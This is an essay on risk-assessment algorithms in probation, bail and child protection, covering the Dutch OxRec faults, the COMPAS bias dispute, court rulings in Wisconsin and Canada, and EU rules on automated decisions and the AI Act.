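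Neither reply addressed van Dijck's point that a measure of socio-economic status can also measure ethnicity. Fazel and his co-authors' estimate is another argument against keeping the neighbourhood score. Under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an agency may use an input that is probably a proxy for race or nationality only if it makes the tool substantially better, among other conditions. If the neighbourhood score hardly affects the result, it is unlikely to meet that condition. The Institute also treats income as a probable proxy, and nobody had tested how much income added to the tool.

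The inspectors found that the services had failed to justify either input and concluded that using them was prohibited. Neither the inspectors nor the services had measured whether people with a migration background received higher scores than others equally likely to reoffend, so the size of any harm is unknown.

The government's position in 2026 was more cautious than the Inspectorate's. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, answered written questions from Coenradie, an MP. She promised an investigation and wrote that the services would remove an input only if it led to unjustified distinctions. She accepted that ignoring such inputs could make the risk estimates less realistic.

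### The pause

The Inspectorate told the services' directors about its first findings in July 2025. The services kept using OxRec for another seven months, although they corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn. In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the state secretary explained that a pause affected the daily work of many officers and that the services needed time to agree on new procedures. The Inspectorate had thought it logical to either fix all the faults quickly or stop using the tool, but it noted the services' warning that stopping would seriously disrupt their work.

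The three probation organisations paused their use of OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's report came out. Jessica Westerik, a director of one of the organisations, called the conclusions "confronting as well as valuable", according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. The government told parliament in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that officers would still estimate the risk of reoffending, using the structured questionnaire without OxRec, and that a colleague would check their work.

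That may be a sensible temporary measure, but the letter cites no evidence that these judgements are more accurate than the ones officers made with a faulty OxRec. Skitka's experiment with pairs also suggests that a second person will not necessarily catch errors.

The ministry wants to bring OxRec back once the services have verified the software and made the other improvements. It has promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. In August the Algorithm Register still listed the tool as "in development" and a new validation on Dutch data as under way. That entry was last changed in February. The sexual offence tools remain in use.

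### Effects on advice and sentences

Nobody has studied whether the faulty scores changed anyone's sentence. The Inspectorate did not examine how far they affected the officers' advice, or what prosecutors and courts did with that advice. The state secretary answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of an algorithm, but this offers limited reassurance because nobody had looked. Westerik could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but she told a television programme that she thought it very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reported.

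A spokesperson for the Council for the Judiciary pointed out that judges consider all the facts, of which probation advice is only one, according to ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*. This makes a large effect on any one sentence less likely, but a small effect across tens of thousands of reports a year could still have affected many people.

The ministry argues that nobody can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. This is true of a single case but too pessimistic for the whole caseload, because the services could recalculate each score correctly from the officers' answers they have collected since 2018. The Inspectorate noted that they could have used these data to retrain the model.

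Researchers could then compare people whose correct scores were the same but whose displayed scores differed. Suppose two groups of clients should both have scored 48%, but one group's reports showed 43% and the other's showed 54%. If officers judged the second group to be more dangerous, and the groups were otherwise alike, the faulty scores had probably influenced the officers. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault in Allegheny County similarly. The groups would not be perfectly alike, since the swap affected prisoners and non-prisoners differently. Researchers could also compare officers' judgments before and after the repair in autumn 2025, since officers then used the same tool for a few months with the formulas the right way round.

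### The dispute over COMPAS

Outsiders who can't read a program can still learn a lot from its scores. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained the COMPAS risk scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Their article, *Machine Bias*, argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair, and both sides could cite accurate figures from the same data.

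| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. Northpointe relied on the last row. A medium or high rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, so a judge could interpret it the same way for everyone.

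No tool could have satisfied both sides. Suppose that 500 people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 300 reoffend in another group of the same size. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. In the first group, it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 180 reoffenders and 120 others, so it wrongly flags only 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend.

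Alexandra Chouldechova, who later studied the AFST, expressed this as an equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's reoffending rate, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. If *p* differs between two groups but PPV is the same, FPR and FNR can't both be the same unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

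The equation shows that ProPublica's finding could arise without a faulty formula or a prejudiced programmer. The difference may still have been harmful, because the people in the second row of the table were rated as risks but did not reoffend. The reoffending rates used in the equation also count arrests, so they depend partly on policing. ProPublica's statistics covered the scores and not what judges did with them, so the dispute was only about the tool.

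### Design choices in Pittsburgh, agreement in Spain

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, several of them from the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that decisions the AFST's developers treated as technical amount to policy. One example is the rule that a household gets the score of its highest-scoring child. Another is the use of jail and mental health records, which a family can't erase however much its life improves. A program that carried out these choices perfectly would pass the kind of software check that OxRec failed, so auditing the choices themselves means asking who made them and what effect the alternatives would have had.

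The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the AFST discriminated against people with disabilities. The department had announced no finding by early 2025.

Staff agree with two Spanish tools much more often than with OxRec. Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a partner or former partner again after she has reported him. Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept VioGén's automatic rating in about 95% of cases. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk of reoffending and other events, and staff changed its result in only about 3% of assessments.

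These rates don't show that Spanish police and prison staff trust their tools more than Dutch probation officers did. Police can raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, so officers who think a rating is too high can't override it. Staff also answer the questions used to calculate the score and, like screeners in Allegheny County, may be able to influence it without recording an override. Eticas audited both tools largely from the outside, using interviews and public information. It could describe how people experienced the systems, but could not test the software or measure how often staff were right to agree.

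### The access that each fault required

| Problem | What it took to find it | Who had that |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood and income in OxRec | The published list of questions | Anyone; van Dijck raised the neighbourhood score in 2020 |
| Old Swedish data and changed definitions | The published validation study | Anyone |
| Unequal error rates in COMPAS | Scores and later arrests for thousands of people | The county and the company; ProPublica after a records request |
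| Swapped formulas in OxRec | The program, or one person's answers and score to compare with the formula | The probation services; the Inspectorate from 2025 |
| One-sided training and the order of the screens | Internal material and the working system | The probation services; the Inspectorate from 2025 |
| Officers misled by wrong scores | Corrected scores matched to officers' judgements | The probation services, which have published no such comparison |

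Publishing the formula exposed some of these problems, but it did not show that the software departed from it. Only the services and the Inspectorate could see the program, and the services did not check it properly. The last problem in the table is the hardest to investigate from outside, because doing so requires both the tool's inputs and a record of what each officer decided. An inspector with the legal power to demand both could answer the question without waiting for a randomised trial.

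## Legal rules on who checks the tool and who decides

The law determines whether anyone has to look for such faults. Legislators and courts can place the duty on the agency that uses a tool, the company that makes it or the person who reads the score. Rulings from Wisconsin and Canada show how much this choice matters. In both cases, officials had scored a man with tools that nobody had properly tested on the population he belonged to.

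### A warning for the judge

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included his COMPAS scores, which were high for all three risks that COMPAS measured. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge gave them as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

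Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score because Northpointe treated the formula's weights as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously let his sentence stand. It reasoned that he could still check the score's inputs, because the report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). Checking the inputs would be little help against a fault like OxRec's, in which the tool miscalculated scores from correct answers.

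The justices did limit what judges may do with COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the formula secret;
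- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developers did not design the tool for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. The court allows judges to use a low score to justify diverting someone from prison, but not to use any score to decide whether someone goes to prison. For a borderline defendant, these are the same decision. Chief Justice Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and a transcript will rarely show which a judge did.

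The evidence that the judge had not relied on the score came largely from his own later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. He may have been right, since he also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. But people can misjudge how much a score influences them, as one screener in Allegheny County did.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin wrote that places using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, but it did not require a Wisconsin study before judges could use COMPAS. It left each judge to allow for the missing evidence. A judge who reads that a tool may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still doesn't know by how much, or whether it has done so in the case at hand. The justices also had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson noted that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received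 few answers. The court had already refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

### A duty for the prison service

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One was the Static-99, the predecessor of the STATIC-99R that Dutch probation officers use. The developers had built and tested the five tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to seek an independent opinion, but never did.

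The Supreme Court of Canada (2018) ruled, by seven to two, that Canada's prison service had broken a statute requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it used about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant keeping accurate records, and that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only a stronger or weaker predictor. The majority replied that the service must then take steps to use scores that predict strongly. The two dissenting judges agreed with the government that the service only had to record the test scores correctly.

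Ewert only had to show that the service had known for years of a credible concern about the tools and done nothing about it, although it had investigated other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. He did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about these prisoners, and his expert witness couldn't say whether any cultural bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. To keep using the five tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and then change or abandon them if necessary. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that their tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. That is slightly stronger than the judgment, which requires research but does not specify how well a tool must perform.

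The Canadian approach is better suited to the problem, because an agency can commission a validation study and a judge at a sentencing hearing can't. But the difference comes more from Canada's legislation than from its judges. Ewert won only because of the statute on accurate information. He also made constitutional claims, as Loomis had, but lost them because the court found no proof that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, or that they worked so badly that using them was irrational.

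His victory also had a limited effect. Eighteen years after his first complaint, the court declared that the service had breached its duty, but it did not overturn any decision officials made using the tools.

### When the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency may not be able to avoid the rule simply by having an employee approve each result.

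In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the company had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the bank would not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

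This reasoning would put responsibility on whoever produces a risk score, even if a human signs the decision. It also leaves less room for secrecy than the Wisconsin ruling. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

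The reach of the SCHUFA ruling is uncertain. It concerned lending, and a separate EU directive with a similar restriction on automated decisions covers much of criminal justice. The court also did not say how strongly someone must draw on a score to meet its test. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. To apply the test to OxRec, a court would need to know what probation officers would have decided without it, which their agreement rate doesn't show.

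Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also permits more automated decisions than the old rule did, provided that people can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as many child protection tools do.

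Suppose a British social worker sees a high score for the hungry boy's household, spends two minutes on the file and orders an investigation. The Act does not specify whether two minutes is enough. Her involvement looks more meaningful if she had information the tool lacked and could have dismissed the report without penalty, but the case record may not show either.

According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch data protection authority has advised more specifically that a person who intervenes must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The inspectors concluded that probation officers did not understand OxRec well enough to recognise which clients it was less reliable for. They also found that the services had not carried out the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR required for OxRec and the three sexual offence tools.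 These assessments are written studies of the risks to the people concerned.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places duties on both the makers and the users of a tool. These duties are stricter for some purposes than for others.

| Use of an AI system | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned by Article 5(1)(d) |
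| Helping law enforcement authorities assess the risk of offending or reoffending, but not from profiling alone | High-risk (Annex III, point 6) |
| Helping judges research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case | High-risk (Annex III, point 8) |
| Judging who is eligible for essential public benefits and services | High-risk (Annex III, point 5) |
| Deciding which reports about children to investigate | Not listed |

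The gap in the last row is surprising, given how much an investigation can affect a family. If a European agency used a tool like the AFST to offer families support, that use might fall under the rule on public services, but using it to choose whom to investigate does not clearly fit any category. The ban would probably not apply either, because the AFST predicts a child's removal, not a crime. The agency would still have to comply with the GDPR, whose restriction on automated decisions is not limited to listed uses.

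The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, tested, documented and built with suitable data. The data must take account of the place and setting where the system will be used. This is relevant to a tool like OxRec, which was trained on Swedish prisoners and used on Dutch suspects. These duties fall mostly on the provider, usually the developer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias. Agencies that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

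Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness of the bias may not do much to prevent it. In Skitka's experiment, training students about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a wrong score.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the uses in Annex III in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Public authorities have longer for systems already in use. The Inspectorate's report, published before the postponement, gives 2 August 2030 as the date by which OxRec would have to meet most of the requirements. The deadline can come sooner if an existing system's design changes significantly after the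 main rules take effect. The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025.

The ban makes the officer's role legally important. The Inspectorate thought OxRec looked at first sight like a prohibited system, because it uses profiling to predict whether people will commit crimes. It classed the tool as high-risk rather than prohibited only because an officer made the final assessment, which did not rest on profiling alone. Yet it doubted that the officers' contribution was always meaningful. If officers simply adopted the score, the main argument for exempting OxRec from the ban would fail.

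### Whether OxRec is AI at all

All of this assumes that OxRec is an AI system. The probation services told the inspectors that it isn't, because it doesn't keep learning while in use, and so they had done nothing to prepare for the Act. This argument is weak because the Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment, which makes adapting optional. Many machine-learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them.

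A better argument concerns the Act's requirement that an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce an output. The Inspectorate considers that OxRec does this, because a statistical method, Cox regression, derived its weights from past prisoners' records. In July 2026, four Dutch academics questioned how clear this was in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?") (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026). They point out that Cox regression dates from the 1970s. Researchers decide in advance which factors to include and how they combine, and the method calculates only how much each one counts. A neural network, by contrast, can identify from the data that young people with many convictions form a distinct group, without researchers specifying that combination.

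That distinction doesn't settle the matter either, because simple spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists usually call them machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues note that the label depends partly on the academic field and on the purpose. Researchers in classical statistics mainly try to explain relationships, while those in machine learning try to predict new cases. OxRec is meant to predict, which counts in favour of the Inspectorate's view.

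The European Commission's guidelines exclude some very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec is more complicated because it combines several risk factors. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could apply a stricter test for whether a system infers anything.

Bijlsma and colleagues are also unconvinced by the Inspectorate's decision to exempt the STATIC-99R and the other two sexual offence tools. The Inspectorate reasoned that people had devised their scoring rules, whereas OxRec's weights came from data. But the developers of those tools also used statistical research to choose their factors. The Act's exception for rules written by humans seems meant for software that carries out simple instructions, such as finding every customer who bought a certain product last month.

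The same problem would arise if European agencies used the American tools. The AFST would count as AI on the Inspectorate's reasoning, because its weights also came from data. The PSA would be harder to classify, because its whole-number points appear to be rounded results from a regression. Some risk tools also exist as paper forms that officers fill in by hand. These forms don't meet the definition's requirement that a system be "machine-based", even if they would give the same person the same score as the software.

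A broad definition could extend the Act to much of ordinary statistics, including credit scoring and medical risk calculators, while a narrow one could exclude the tools the legislature had in mind when it listed reoffending as a high-risk use. Even under the broad definition, not all of these uses would be high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two, and the Court of Justice will ultimately decide. Until then, an agency's duty to test a tool may depend on whether a computer or a committee chose the weights, even though this makes little difference to the person being scored. Canada's law on accurate information avoids this problem because it covers any information the prison service uses about a prisoner.

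### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, argues that legislators expect too much of human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful.

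He first presents evidence that people can't do what these policies require, because they misjudge an algorithm's accuracy, defer to bad advice and override good advice. He then argues that the policies also do harm. An agency can defend a doubtful tool by pointing out that a human always decides, which creates a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, that human gets the blame instead of the people who built or bought the tool.

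In the hungry boy's case, the screener might dismiss the report and the boy might then come to harm. If the household had scored 9, the county could say that the score was only advice and that she should have seen the danger. If it had scored 18 and she had persuaded her supervisor to dismiss the report, the county could say that she ignored a warning. She would be the obvious person to blame either way, although she did not choose the tool, its target outcome or its thresholds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

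Green concludes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, not that they should let algorithms decide. They would need evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and would submit the justification for public review and approval. Frontline staff would then not be left to cope with a tool that nobody had properly examined.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that Green overstates people's inability to oversee algorithms. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which participants had almost no information beyond what the algorithm used, whereas screeners in Allegheny County used family histories to correct many scores that were too low. If people can oversee a tool when they have independent information and the authority to act on it, legislators should require those conditions, as the AI Act partly does, rather than abandon oversight.

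A human decision-maker also matters for reasons other than accuracy. A mother can explain to a screener that her son's grandmother has moved in, and a defendant can ask a judge to explain a decision and then appeal it. These opportunities are worth protecting even if the human makes slightly more mistakes than the tool.

This reply answers the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but Green's argument doesn't need a claim that strong. The reply doesn't answer his complaint about accountability. No probation officer, however well trained, could have seen that OxRec's formulas were the wrong way round, and no judge in Wisconsin could have made up for a missing validation study by reading a warning about it. The two positions still overlap, because Green would accept human oversight that an agency had shown to work. They differ over whether an agency can use the tool before it has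 that evidence. Most of the rules described here allow it, whereas Green's proposal would make the agency wait.

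## Whether people should be examined as closely as the tool

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt a tool. Agencies can't show this by testing the formula, because oversight also depends on how well staff predict harm without the tool and how well they recognise a bad score.

Whether a risk tool is worth using depends on how often people are right without it. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (Keddell, 2019) reports that at New Zealand's national intake service for child protection, social workers were right about future harm 60% of the time and a tool was right 66% of the time. Someone could reasonably argue that six percentage points don't justify searching through families' records, but making that argument requires knowing the social workers' accuracy as well as the tool's.

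### Judges' prediction errors

In bail decisions the gap between people and software may be much larger. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants in New York City would miss court, then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, summarise the results as a fall in crime of up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or a fall in jailing of up to 41.9% with no more crime. ("Crime" here mainly means missed court dates.)

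Both figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need this assumption. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used the model to select some of them for jail, until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Since all these defendants had been released, the researchers knew how each had behaved. The model's selections were still better than the stricter judges' decisions. The comparison is fair as long as lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

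Ashesh Rambachan (2024) asked how many judges make mistakes that differences in strictness can't explain. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 30% of whom then miss court, and jails another group, of whom at most 20% would have done so. The 20% limit comes from the results of more lenient judges, who released similar people. A strict judge might jail both groups and a lenient one might release both, but no level of strictness explains jailing only the safer group. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges made systematic mistakes of this kind.

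His test requires deciding which facts matter to judges only as signs of risk. Otherwise, mercy towards young defendants, as in Virginia, could be counted as a mistake. The estimate is also a minimum, because judges who pass the test may still predict badly.

These studies and the grading of 62 bail judges' overrides are good evidence that many judges make avoidable mistakes. They are weaker evidence for the tools that courts use. Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). The PSA is far simpler, and following it in Dane County would have led to more needless cash bail.

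### Magistrates with different rules

People can also be inconsistent. Manchanda and colleagues studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case the magistrate could grant a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or demand a secured bond. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant was under a certain age.

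They found one that matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. However, they had first removed about 18% of the cases because no good set of questions predicted them. Before this step, the best match ranged from about 60% to 99%. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched most decisions. (The researchers also used a measure that gives equal weight to grants and refusals. After the removal, the questions scored 82% on it for one magistrate and 93% for another.)

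Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and found that every one involved an error on a form, a record from another county or a detail that the database left out. They call all of this noise, but in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation much of it is *U*, relevant information that the data lack. In two cases of family assault with similar records, for example, the outcomes differed because one attack was more severe. Human judgement is supposed to pick up such differences, so removing these cases makes magistrates' decisions look more formulaic than they are.

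The study's evidence of inconsistency is more worrying. The researchers paired cases with similar records. In their summary, they report that the same magistrate decided both cases the same way 76% of the time, but elsewhere they put most magistrates at 60% to 70%. Two different magistrates made the same decision only about 55% of the time.

If most magistrates usually refuse personal bonds, they would agree more than 55% of the time by chance, so the researchers would be wrong to describe that figure as close to random guessing. Two people who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time. Agreement was probably lower because some magistrates grant personal bonds far more often than others, or because of how the researchers sampled the pairs. Some of the paired cases may also have differed in ways the records didn't show.

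Modelling individual magistrates' decisions can reveal patterns that an audit of a risk score would not find. Magistrates seem to disagree sharply about young defendants. When the researchers applied their models of two magistrates to the same defendants, the models gave different predictions for 94% of those aged 24 or under. The decision for a 22-year-old could therefore depend on which magistrate was on duty. Whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 most useful predictors in the models of 12 of the 21 magistrates. This doesn't prove that race affected their decisions, since race may stand in for something else, but it would justify a closer look.

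### Like cases in child protection

Child protection workers differ too. Keddell, a social work researcher, reports that in her research with Ian Hyslop, New Zealand social workers saw Māori children as at greater risk than other children in the same situation. In another New Zealand study, which local office handled the case was the fourth strongest of 15 predictors of whether the agency would confirm abuse, after the researchers allowed for the other factors. Some of this may reflect real differences between areas that the records missed, but each office's culture probably plays a part.

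Not every study finds such bias. Spanish caseworkers judged the severity of abuse the same whatever the family's ethnicity or income. Students about to become social workers, however, rated physical abuse as more severe if the family was poor. Keddell suggests experience may explain the difference.

These inconsistencies can also get into the tool. If one office treats a child's exposure to domestic violence as abuse and another doesn't, a model trained on their records may give children in the first office's area higher scores for the same experience. An auditor who looked only at the calculation would miss this, so checking a tool properly involves checking the people whose decisions it was trained on.

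### Reasons to examine the tool more closely

A tool and a worker are dangerous in different ways, because one bad formula affects every case. Keddell describes a tool from Eckerd Connect and Mindshare Technology that child protection officials in Chicago abandoned. It rated 4,000 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, yet missed children who did come to serious harm. A screener with equally poor judgement would affect only her own cases, and a colleague might disagree with her. If the same faulty software scores every case, as OxRec's did, nobody in the office has a different score to compare it with.

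Scores also look objective. Keddell accepts that people can be arbitrary and biased, and that social work has often served oppressive policies, but she argues that algorithms repeat these problems and make them worse because they appear scientific and are hard to explain. The evidence on judges and screeners only partly supports this, since many of them overrule scores or find fault with them. Her concern is more convincing when applied to families. A mother who hears that her household is "high risk" has less standing than a judge to dispute the score, and may not know that a score exists.

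A worker can also answer questions. If the hungry boy's mother explains that his grandmother has moved in and the screener doesn't change her mind, a supervisor can ask the screener why. Having to give a reason may also make her more careful to follow it next time. But her answer may be wrong. One Allegheny County screener, for example, gave an incorrect account of the AFST's influence.

A simple tool is easier to test than a person in one respect. Anyone with the formula can remove a missed hearing from a defendant's record and see exactly how much the score falls. The same test doesn't work on a judge, because she can't decide the case again as if she had never seen it.

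### The dispute over a double standard

Philosophers have argued about whether it is fair to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that this double standard is usually a mistake. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but can't observe how her brain weighed them, and her stated reasons may not be the real ones. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's use of discretion or view of a witness's honesty.

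Zerilli and colleagues would therefore want an algorithm's decisions explained with the kind of reasons that people give each other, such as which facts counted most or what would have changed the result. They would not usually demand an account of its inner workings. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) describes, think people hold algorithms to a higher standard than humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

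In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the argument into two steps. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. The second step is weak because evidence that people are opaque could also be a reason to ask for more transparency from both, or from whichever can provide it more easily.

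Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should be held to a higher standard than people. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the Boeing 737 Max's nose was too high, and the aircraft's software pushed it down. It is correct to say, in everyday terms, that the software acted on a false belief, but this leaves out the design flaw that investigators needed to find, the system's heavy reliance on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change such a design, but they can't do the same with a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does, which justifies the higher standard.

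The error in OxRec supports their argument. If a report had explained that a man's score was high because he used drugs and had several convictions, it would have given the kind of reason Zerilli and colleagues ask for. That reason would not have revealed that the software had swapped two formulas.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about neural networks whose internal features don't match anything people can put into words. They think it may be impossible to give everyday reasons for what these networks do, leaving only a technical explanation. This argument matters less for tools like the PSA and the AFST, which are weighted sums.

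Zerilli and colleagues argue more convincingly about results than about explanations. They say the level of scrutiny should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. They consider the objection that a single algorithm can affect millions of people, and reply that a supreme court's rulings affect everyone too and that a bigger impact simply means higher stakes.

If so, their own principle supports examining a tool more closely than any single worker, because a probation officer who advises on 100 people a year has less influence than a formula that scores tens of thousands. The fair comparison is between the tool and the whole workforce, which handles the same cases, so it makes sense to examine those two equally closely. Few agencies could claim to know as much about their staff's accuracy as about their formula's.

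### The same standard, different methods

An agency can hold people and tools to the same standard by asking the same four questions about both, even if it tests them in different ways.

| Question | How to check the tool | How to check the people |
|---|---|---|
| How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Compare scores with later outcomes | Compare judgements with later outcomes |
| Do like cases get like results? | Rerun a case with one answer changed | Give different workers the same written case, with one detail changed for some of them |
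| What produced this result? | Read the formula and test the software against it | Ask for reasons and compare them with a run of decisions |
| How can the agency put it right? | Change the formula once | Offer training and feedback, or change how it reviews overrides |

Zerilli and colleagues distinguish checks on credentials from checks on performance. A screener's degree is a credential, and so is a certificate that a vendor obtains before selling its software. Neither shows how often the screener or the software is right. Zerilli and colleagues would require both checks for sensitive work such as parole and social work.

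These checks test the tool and the worker separately. An agency also has to know how they perform together, so it needs a record of what the worker thought before seeing the score.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose two counties use a tool that recommends whether to investigate each report. Screeners record a provisional yes or no, see the recommendation and then make a final decision. An auditor examines 1,000 decisions in each county and is assumed to know the right answer in every case. The figures are invented.

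In both counties, the screener's first judgement matches the tool's recommendation in 700 cases, and the screener keeps it. In the 300 cases where they differ, the screener switches to the tool's recommendation in 80 and keeps the first judgement in 220.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in which the tool was right | 50 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Refusals to switch in which the screener was right | 100 of 220 | 150 of 220 |
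| Human alone: right answers in the 300 | 130 | 210 |
| Human with tool: right answers in the 300 | 150 | 170 |
| Tool alone: right answers in the 300 | 170 | 90 |
| Final agreement rate in all 1,000 | 78% | 78% |

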